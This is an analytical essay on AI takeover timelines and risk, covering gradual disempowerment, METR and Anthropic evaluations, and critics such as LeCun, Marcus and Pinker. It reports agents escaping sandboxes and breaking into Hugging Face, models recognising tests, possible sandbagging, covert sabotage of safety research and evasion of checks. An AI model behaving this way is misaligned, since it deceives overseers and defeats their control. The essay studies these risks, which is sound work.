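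The smaller disruptions are dangerous because they make each other harder to repair. For example, after years of convincing fake videos, people might distrust official announcements. If a cyberattack then cut off the power, many would ignore the emergency instructions, the disorder would delay repairs, and businesses that could have survived a short blackout would go bankrupt. That would leave less money to protect the grid against the next attack.

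Suppose a shock big enough to break a healthy society comes about once in a thousand years, while one big enough to break a badly weakened society comes about once in fifty. If AI weakens a healthy society that badly, its annual risk of breaking rises from 0.1% to 2%, even if AI systems become no more capable in the meantime and the final shock has nothing to do with AI.

Kasirzadeh's own scenario is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake content has made sensible public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The date is not a forecast. She considers the timing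 uncertain, and her general diagram of the process has no units on its time axis.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived and recovered. She replies that the world is now so interconnected that a crisis in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That is a good reason to expect a wider collapse than in the past, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Survivors would still have farmland, tools and libraries. Her scenario seems more convincing as a way for AI to contribute to hundreds of millions of deaths than to end humanity's prospects permanently.

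### Why AI may take decades to spread

All of these scenarios require AI to spread through ordinary life. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's transformative effects will take decades. They distinguish four things that people often group together as "AI progress". *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as language models, and is the only one of the four that a laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up. *Innovation* turns methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the longer process in which the product spreads and workplaces, laws and habits change around it.

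Factory electrification, an example in Narayanan's World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, shows why the last stage can take so long. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained fairly little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings around small motors on individual machines and reorganised the work.

AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can kill. Prospect cites two of the essay's examples, self-driving cars and the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A widely used sepsis tool looked accurate in its developer's tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed about two-thirds of cases. Self-driving cars have to handle a huge number of rare situations, and engineers discover many of them only by driving. A smarter model may help with both, but hospitals and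 regulators will still want to see it work for a while before they trust it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and expect controlling it to make up a growing share of human work. They don't think this requires a scientific breakthrough, because a firm can limit what a system has access to, monitor what it does and keep a way to switch it off. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, so they see no point in planning around it. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

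Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. Readers sometimes wrongly take them to mean that AI will soon stop improving. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. An AI might design an excellent replacement in an hour, but the agencies involved would still have to agree on it, pay for it and install it without closing the airports.

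They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In the latest restatement, a July 2026 keynote titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and adds that he isn't losing sleep over self-improvement. The exception for a discontinuity is large, because people who fear a fast takeover predict one.

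Gradual disempowerment challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's framework more directly than scenarios that require a sudden change, because both sides expect slow change. They disagree about whether firms would keep paying people to supervise AI. Kulveit and colleagues think that firms with strict human oversight would lose to rivals without it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from delegating their decisions to a chatbot. The answer probably varies by field. A hospital that lets AI make fatal mistakes gets sued, while an investment fund that lets AI trade unsupervised might make more money, so human control could easily last for decades in medicine and disappear much sooner in finance.

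### How fast AI has spread so far

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the common claim that ChatGPT's early growth proves AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they say most of these were curious early adopters and that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. They also distinguish having access to AI from using it. O'Reilly reports figures from OpenAI's chief executive for 2025, almost a year after the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. On a given day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using those models. In one survey, most American doctors used AI, but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

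The figures for reasoning models are weaker evidence of slow diffusion than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, so one product update removed much of an apparent barrier to use. Workplaces are harder to change than a product's interface, but some of the delay in diffusion may come from awkward products that companies can quickly fix.

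Economic data from 2026 fit the slow view better. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that GDP growth had been average and American unemployment was below 5%. Thompson adds that employment and wages were still rising among radiologists, whom Hinton had once expected AI to replace. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI still can't do any 2022 job from start to finish without supervision.

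But the economy would also look like this if AI had only just become good enough to replace many workers. In November 2026, METR reported agents that could finish a week's work, and statistics from earlier in the year couldn't show their effects. Unemployment is also a poor measure of jobs that firms decide not to create. The data are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but they provide little evidence about unemployment in 2030.

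AI tools are likely to spread faster inside AI companies than elsewhere, because staff there know the tools and need no regulator's permission to use them. OpenAI's use of agents in research grew quickly in the summer of 2026, but Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its progress that October. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that bottlenecks remain after people adopt a technology, but it isn't evidence that the bottlenecks inside these companies will last for decades.

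A misaligned system inside an AI company could cause harm before hospitals and airports adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, but a company that uses a model to do its own research has already deployed it. In their 2026 essay they also concede that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, grants that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but disputes what follows from this. Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect economic change, and any loss of control that works through the economy, to take decades, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of a takeover that begins in a data centre.

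### Whether people would change course

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would use the time slow change gives them to object. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would own the data centres and could have AI invest their money. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. Only a few dozen people lead the most powerful countries and AI companies, and if alignment were solved, truthful AI advisers could warn them before they lost control. Davidson therefore thinks a small group of people is more likely to end up with power than everyone is to lose it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

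This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it should not reassure most people. In the invented country, working households have no more say under a government that answers to twelve billionaires than under one that answers to nobody. If the billionaires' rule could never end, it might well count as an existential catastrophe too.

Owning capital may also protect people less than Davidson expects. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and formal authority can outlast real power. Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who doesn't decide how to spend them. The monarchy is evidence that rulers can lose power, but it is weaker evidence that they would do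 so without noticing or resisting, since Charles I fought a civil war to keep his power and was executed.

Davidson also argues that much of the work on this problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have more capable AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues think waiting would make it harder to respond. Restricting AI means giving up money or military strength, so firms and countries that do it risk falling behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes another problem, called enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. For example, a country that had trained no human engineers for twenty years could not put people back in charge of its power grid just by voting to.

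Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the public in these scenarios is too passive. He says both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which would make a worldwide loss of control less likely.

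His historical examples only partly support his argument, since he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance also might not make the process safer. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption could come before advanced AI arrives, because people expect it, so a violent conflict over AI might come sooner than the slow decline that resistance was meant to prevent.

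Kulveit and colleagues expect surveillance and autonomous weapons to help governments suppress revolt. Whether they are right depends largely on whether people resist while the police and army still need human workers. In the invented country, if wages, benefits and national income all change at steady rates, taxes on wages provide only about a quarter of government revenue after ten years. Working households are better off by then than at the start, so few people would see any reason to call a general strike in those early years, when it would be most effective.

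## Whether present AI systems could take over

Critics who dismiss the possibility of an AI takeover may mean that present systems couldn't do it, that systems built with present methods never will, or that no AI would want to. Someone can believe any one of these claims and reject the others, and each has different implications for when the danger would come.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster puts the risk of a takeover at 1% a year from the start of 2027. A critic then changes the forecaster's mind on one point:

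| What the forecaster now accepts | Risk by the end of 2036 | Risk by the end of 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| Present systems can't take over, and no system that can will arrive before 2029 | 7.7% | 24.4% |
| Present methods will never produce such a system, and better methods are fifteen years away | 0% | 13.9% |
| AI is half as likely to seek power as the forecaster thought | 4.9% | 13.9% |

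The weakness of present systems hardly changes the totals, because it matters only until better systems arrive. A limit on present methods delays the danger, whereas doubts about whether AI systems would have a motive to take over lower the estimated risk in every year. The last two rows have the same thirty-year total, although only one of them includes a safe period, which lasts fifteen years.

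Many people who warn about an AI takeover agree that present systems are too weak to carry one out. Hubinger, for example, considers existing models low-risk, though he puts the risk for the decade at over 10%. For estimating when a takeover could happen, tests of today's models are therefore most useful for judging how much more capable AI would have to become.

### What METR's tests found

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on research. The model completed a few that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several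 weeks.

The tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities, so METR's conclusion also relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The problem persists, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November results describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, mainly using information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own. In one, called Sunlight, the model must carry out open-ended research and write a report. Another is a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Later that month, METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. It assessed whether the model would dramatically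 speed up research at Anthropic, but did not try to judge whether the model was aligned.

The speedrun also provided much of the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks whose results a computer can check. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this. Anthropic could edit METR's summaries of the three later models before publication, although METR approved the final wording and took no payment.

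An AI that can do a task may not be able to do it every time. By November, recent models could finish tasks a working week long, but only half the time. Suppose a takeover required twenty such tasks in a row and any failure would expose the plan. An AI that succeeds at each task half the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance of completing all twenty. At 90% reliability its chance would be 12%, and at 99% it would be 82%.

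The real odds are surely higher than one in a million, because an AI could retry some failed steps unnoticed, and many copies could try different plans. But the calculation shows why present weakness is a poor guide to how long it will last. For years, models might seem unable to carry out a long, dangerous plan, then become capable of it after a fairly modest improvement in reliability.

### Running without people

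To stay in power, an AI would have to keep itself running. It would need copies on computers its developers don't control, and it would have to hold on to those computers while their owners and governments tried to get them back. Eventually it would also need robots or willing people to repair the hardware.

METR's summaries contain little about whether present AI systems could take over, because they cover how much the models could speed up AI research. A model might be excellent at training small language models but unable to keep control of a stolen server for a week. The sceptics and worried forecasters who debated each other in 2023 thought that proof of an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown would be among the most useful evidence for settling their disagreement, and a training speedrun can't provide that proof.

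Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the problem more through argument than through a single test. It considers a model that copies itself to outside computers, and one that keeps running inside Anthropic's own systems without permission. Anthropic thinks it would probably prevent catastrophic harm of this kind if the cause were a form of misalignment it already knew about, or one that appeared only in particular situations. It is less confident about misalignment that affected all of a model's behaviour without anyone knowing, and says it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case.

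These judgements are about Anthropic's monitoring and security as well as its models. The same model would be more dangerous at a company that didn't monitor it, so the judgements don't automatically apply to other developers or to anyone who steals a model.

### Anthropic's rating of its own models

The *Risk Report* covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. The strongest was an internal system called Model 2, slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after those incidents.

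Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, few of which require the model to seize power itself. For example, a model could quietly put less effort into safety research, hide a flaw in software for a later model to use, or tamper with the data that will train its successors. Such sabotage by an AI far too weak to take over in 2026 could make a takeover in 2030 more likely, and it might be too late to prevent it by the time the stronger system arrived.

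Anthropic's argument rests mainly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round the checks on their behaviour. Many of its other claims depend on this one. For example, the fact that nobody has seen any sabotage is good evidence that there has been little, unless the models can hide it. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

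A company rating its own product has an interest in the answer, so outside reviews help, though these varied widely in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report itself. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have blocked it, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different part of the report and agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively concludes that misalignment risk from the November model was also low.

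A "low" risk from present models is compatible with Hubinger's estimate of above 10%. If models like today's posed a risk of 0.1% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the risk over ten years would be about 1%. Most of the risk in Hubinger's estimate would then have to come from models that don't exist yet.

### Speeding up the next models

METR and Anthropic agree less about how much present models speed up the development of better ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model is far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and that Anthropic's internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR thinks the July models may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning.

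Mowshowitz reports that METR, after a closer look at Anthropic in October, estimated that AI was making research there about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times as fast. He objects strongly to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for automated research. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic could still say the speedup was just below a doubling, but the difference is well within the estimate's uncertainty.

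For forecasting dates, which side of the threshold a model falls on matters less than how much it speeds up research. Research that would have taken five years at the old pace takes about 2.6 years at 1.9 times the speed and 1.7 years at 3 times, if the speed-up holds and nothing else slows the work. So a model that can't take over, and can't replace a single researcher, may still shorten the wait for one that can.

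The estimate seems high compared with Anthropic's own figure for August, which is that Claude led 26% of the work. That share by itself would make research only 1.35 times as fast, and a speed-up of 1.9 times would require a share of 47%. AI can also speed up work that people lead, which would explain some of the difference, but the gap still shows how rough these measures are.

Outsiders can do little to resolve this question. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

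### What a passed test is worth

A safety test gives a model a chance to misbehave. If the model recognises the test, it may behave well for that reason alone, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity.

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model would seize power if it could. They give it a fake opportunity. An aligned model always declines. A misaligned one declines whenever it recognises the test, and otherwise takes the opportunity nine times out of ten. The model declines:

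| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that the model is misaligned, once it has passed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 18.5% |
| 100% | 20% |

If a misaligned model always recognises the test, a pass should not change the testers' estimate at all. If the model had an independent 50% chance of recognising each test, ten passes in a row would bring the 20% down to less than 0.1%. But the chances probably aren't independent, because whatever gives away one artificial test, such as an oddly convenient password, may well give away the other nine.

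Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model treats a situation as a test and this affects a real choice. An investigator uses tools to examine the model's internal activity as well as what it writes, and a second AI scores each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's treating the situation as a test affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the conversations with Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

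The remaining 57% are not all cases in which the model was fooled, because a model that recognised a test but behaved as it would have anyway would get a lower score. The 43% also does not mean that the model was hiding bad intentions in those conversations. As cheema complains, Anthropic reports that recognition affected choices but says little about how, or by how much.

Believing that a situation is a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In one cybersecurity incident, Mythos 5 took harmful actions on the real internet while repeatedly stating in its written reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its surroundings that it was not. Anthropic then altered the record of the incident to make this evidence plainer. The model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. A model that mistakes reality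 for a test could be dangerous without any wish to deceive.

Tests of ability have a different weakness, which is that a model might fail on purpose. A failure shows inability only if the model was trying. Success is much harder to fake, except by cheating, so METR's positive findings, such as the big improvement on checkable tasks, are more reliable than its negative ones. The errors METR saw in June look more like ordinary bad judgement than deliberate failure, but the errors alone aren't enough to rule out deliberate failure.

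In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (September 2026), an OpenAI researcher argues that the problem will get worse and that people have underestimated it. The researcher says future models will read the safety procedures, understand their own situation and explain persuasively how aligned they are, and that scores on alignment measures will rise as they have on other benchmarks. The researcher suspects that models may already be as capable as they can get before reassuring results stop being trustworthy.

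If that is right, such tests could stop being informative before anyone builds an AI capable of taking over. But the argument is uncomfortable because no future good behaviour could count against it. The obvious remedy is to use tools that examine a model's internal activity, which may be harder for the model to disguise than its answers. Nobody knows how well those tools will work on much stronger models.

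### The July break-in

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated set of computers. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counts three such major incidents by early September, in which agents got out and did things nobody had authorised.

LeCun draws almost no conclusion about AI from the incidents. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October interview with *Fortune* in which LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about them and called them "totally preventable". He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes and said many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. He thought the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to.

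Moody similarly dislikes the word "rogue", which he thinks makes software sound human and obscures the real issues. He also points to human failings. OpenAI's agents once used an old German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks, and the company seems to have known for months before telling the public.

The OpenAI researcher agrees that basic precautions could have prevented the attacks, but thinks this misses the lesson. Even someone who knew about every security mistake in advance would not have predicted how the agents behaved, including their sacrificing themselves for the group. Training had given them odd tendencies that were merely correlated with earning rewards. The researcher argues that companies can fix those rewards and security holes and still not get the goals they train for.

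These conclusions are more compatible than they sound. A better sandbox would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do. LeCun's claim that they did what people asked is the weaker part of his case. OpenAI presumably didn't want its agents to attack another company, so if they broke in to complete a task, they were misaligned, though that is very different from wanting to rule the world.

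None of these incidents was a takeover, or close to one. They are evidence that agents can have unintended goals and that large companies sometimes fail to contain agents, as many accounts of a takeover assume. They provide much less evidence about whether agents could win a long contest against people who knew they were in one. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026), the president of METR, told a September hearing on rogue AI that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done.

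LeCun's point that the failures were preventable is also less reassuring than he suggests, because the companies involved had plenty of money and good reason to avoid embarrassment, yet still didn't take precautions he considers basic. If they make similar mistakes with a system that can take over, identifying the faulty sandbox afterwards won't help.

### LeCun and the limits of present methods

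In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called AI taking over the world science fiction and said current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), a Korean report. He said that outside mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already gathered. He also said that it doesn't understand the physical world well, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of AI that can predict what happens next and do things it hasn't been trained to do.

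Few people who warn of AI catastrophe would dispute LeCun's view that current AI is too weak to take over. But he also claims that the missing ability requires a new kind of system. If he is right, the timing of a catastrophe depends on an invention whose date nobody can predict. LeCun chairs AMI Labs, which is building such systems, so he has a commercial reason to say that language models fall short, though the role also gives him reason to know what they lack.

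Recent results make the gap look smaller than LeCun suggests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published four weeks after he spoke in Seoul, reports that the model settled two unsolved questions about black holes, came up with its own designs for three electronic devices that worked, and made substantial progress on robotics tests. LeCun had already made an exception for mathematics, and black-hole physics is largely mathematics. The devices are harder to dismiss as repetition, because people can build a circuit and test whether it works. Still, a company chooses its best examples for an announcement, and better robotics scores fall far short of showing that a robot could keep a power station running.

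LeCun's exceptions for mathematics and software are a problem for his argument, because both are central to AI research and the fast routes to a takeover begin with AI that automates that research. An AI that does kitchen tasks badly could still help design a successor that does them well. To rule this out, LeCun would have to show that such an AI couldn't find the new methods he thinks are necessary.

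The OpenAI researcher concedes a lot in reply, writing that the critics "do have a point here". Current models need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent, and after training they are frozen and learn only superficially. Someone who defined intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns experience into competence would rank them far below people. Their high benchmark scores may also partly reflect how hard it is to reproduce the unfamiliar and hostile situations of real life in a test.

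The researcher denies that any of this limits the danger much, because a system can get better at steering the world without learning efficiently. Models can already try a huge variety of research ideas at small scale, analyse enormous amounts of data and apply very advanced mathematics to training problems. AI research is also mostly a well-defined task of improving a few measures, which has usually produced more powerful models.

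This is a good argument that inefficiency needn't stop progress, but it doesn't show that progress will be fast. The researcher acknowledges that other parts of AI research remain slow, including interpreting ambiguous experiments, deciding what to scale up and waiting for large experiments to finish, and that none of these shows a clear trend yet. The researcher's forecast is appropriately loose, giving a "real possibility" of another dramatic improvement in the next few years.

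Inefficient learning would matter most during the takeover itself. A general facing an unfamiliar weapon learns quickly from the first attack, but an AI that needed thousands of examples would not get them. If its weights were frozen after training, it could not learn much from the examples it did get. So a critic could reasonably accept that AI will soon be superb at research and still expect a longer delay before it could defeat people who resisted it. The delay would end if that research produced a system that learned faster.

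LeCun also argued in Seoul that AI develops gradually in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear. He said that with proper standards, building AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Gradual progress would give people more warning but not necessarily much time, because the length of task AI can finish has grown fairly smoothly but quickly, doubling every few months. The comparison with aircraft depends on being able to test for the dangerous fault, and an AI system, unlike a jet engine, may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

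### Whether an AI would want to, and how it would win

Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he repeated the warning on television. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) replied that machines aren't trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", and that they aren't superintelligent. Even if they were superintelligent and trying to take over, he argued, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen anyone do this with any sophistication.

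The first two parts of Marcus's argument are about timing. He thinks superintelligence will presumably exist eventually, and his claim that AI has no motive to take over covers only the near future. So he could be right about 2030 and Hinton could still be right about the next thirty years.

His third objection doesn't depend on a date. He is unconvinced by the account of extinction in the best-known book on the subject, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he thinks people who warn of extinction understand very little about war. He argues that because people live in an enormous number of places and would fight back, killing all of them would be far harder than defeating an army.

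A common reply is that people can expect to lose to a stronger opponent without knowing how it will win, just as a chess beginner can expect to lose to a champion without predicting the moves. That is true, but the beginner can look up the champion's record, and superintelligence has no record in war. Someone relying on the comparison alone could use it to attribute any power to a machine.

A better answer is that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. If it took permanent control and left most people alive, it wouldn't need to hunt down the last survivors. Marcus's objection is therefore much stronger against Hubinger's estimate, which is for the death of all humans, than against Christiano's, which is for an irreversible loss of control.

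Biological weapons would be one way to reach everybody, but present models don't seem close to planning their use alone. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which experts used Mythos 5.2 on a hard problem in biology. Of the 16 participants in that part of the test, 13 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But graders gave none of the reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model made subtle errors of judgement throughout, such as exaggerating how new an idea was. These results support Marcus's view of present systems. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached the next danger level, but doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in advance.

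Marcus warns that AI will cost human lives and that letting companies police themselves is not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He also argues that a decade of talk about extinction has mainly helped AI companies raise money. That may well be true, and it would be a good reason to talk about the risk differently, but it doesn't affect whether the risk is real.

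The psychologist Steven Pinker has long doubted that an intelligent machine would want to take over. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* he argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire for power because the two occur together in humans, who evolved through competition. He described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and argued that engineers can give a machine goals unrelated to domination. He also found it implausible that people smart enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

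The usual answer is that an AI could seek power without an evolved love of it, because power is useful for almost any goal. Pinker's point still counts against the idea that every capable system must become a tyrant. An AI with goals modest enough to achieve in an afternoon would gain little from conquering a country. The OpenAI researcher worries instead about systems meant to solve extremely hard problems and manage huge engineering projects. Such a system would have much more use for land and energy, and the researcher's best guess is that the result would be runaway industrial growth that makes the planet uninhabitable for people.

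Events since 2018 have weakened Pinker's argument about testing. Companies do test their models, but the models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and some agents have escaped their test environments. People may also give AI more control before the tests are good enough, because their competitors are doing so.

In November 2026 Pinker returned to the subject in a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which opens with the darker ending of *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-authored the scenario, had challenged Pinker to a public debate for money. Pinker declined, arguing that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

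Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. He then observes that 2027, the single most likely year in the AI 2027 forecast, was about six weeks away. A reader could easily take this to mean that extinction was forecast for 2027. In the scenario, AI automates AI research around then and doesn't kill people until the middle of 2030. Pinker does mention that the forecast's median dates were later than 2027. If 2027 passes uneventfully, that will be evidence against a fast arrival, but it won't show whether Alexander's undated estimate was too high.

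### Whether the industry chose the question

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that critics who debate probabilities have already conceded too much, and that the real counter-argument is about how the debate is framed. He says the AI industry has set the terms, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and by journalists and politicians who don't know how to question technologists. In his account, the industry presents its staff as geniuses whose creations are dangerous because they are so brilliant, and people then assume that whoever builds the technology must know best what it will do.

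Ball is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its effects. Training a language model teaches an engineer very little about how governments fall or how armies react to a threat. Marcus makes nearly the same complaint about Coxon. Ball calls Coxon a junior researcher, but Marcus considers it absurd to describe someone with over two years on a technical team at OpenAI as entry-level.

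But a claim that serves the industry can still be true. Some of the people making it, including Hinton, have given up jobs in the industry. Marcus, a critic of the companies, thinks there is good reason to believe that at least some of them sincerely hold these fears. Where a belief came from may be a reason to examine it more carefully, but it can't replace that examination. Ball's objection doesn't help us judge whether the danger is five years away, fifty years away or imaginary.

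Ball also finds it odd that Coxon's warning caused such alarm, because people had been saying similar things since at least 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. A warning's age counts against it only if it should have come true by now. In a poll that Bostrom helped run in 2012 and 2013, respondents gave human-level AI an even chance of existing by 2040, and about half the time between the poll and that date is still to come.

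His complaint about who controls the debate is stronger when applied to the evidence on present models. Anthropic builds the models, rates their danger and decided what METR could publish about its research. Outsiders can't fully check the company's most alarming statements or its finding that today's risk is low, so they have reason to be less certain of both, which doesn't favour the critics in particular.

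## How the expected date shapes policy

A danger that is decades away can still justify action now, because preparation takes time and nobody can undo an existential catastrophe. International agreements are especially slow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the United States tested the first atomic bomb. If governments started work on an AI treaty today and took as long, they would finish around 2050, a few years before the end of Hinton's thirty-year period.

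Governments often act only after a disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and about a hundred people died. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Learning this way was tolerable because almost everyone survived. Governments could not respond this way to human extinction, or to an AI system that had permanently taken control from people.

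This doesn't justify every precaution, since precautions can also do permanent harm. If a pause in AI development delays a cure by five years, patients it could have saved will die in the meantime. Delaying precautions also lets people learn more about the danger before they spend money on it. So even someone who takes the risk seriously has to decide how much to spend on prevention and when.

### What prevention is worth

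In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind officials use to decide whether to build a safer road junction, already supports spending much more on prevention than governments do. They think the common argument for such spending, that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, justifies too much. A government that accepted it would have to reduce the risk of extinction even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices, and a democratic government can't do that.

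In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose measures the United States could take against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. About 340 million people live in the United States, so if the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction saves 340,000 American lives on average. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use, the benefit is $3.4 trillion, over eight times the cost. This figure excludes the benefit to people in other countries and to future generations.

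The weak point is the assumed 0.1 percentage point cut in risk, which is a judgement because nobody can measure it. But the benefits of the measures would still cover their cost if they cut the risk by only about 0.012 percentage points.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI will bring at least as large a risk over the next decade. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, or about 5% of GDP a year when spread over twenty years.

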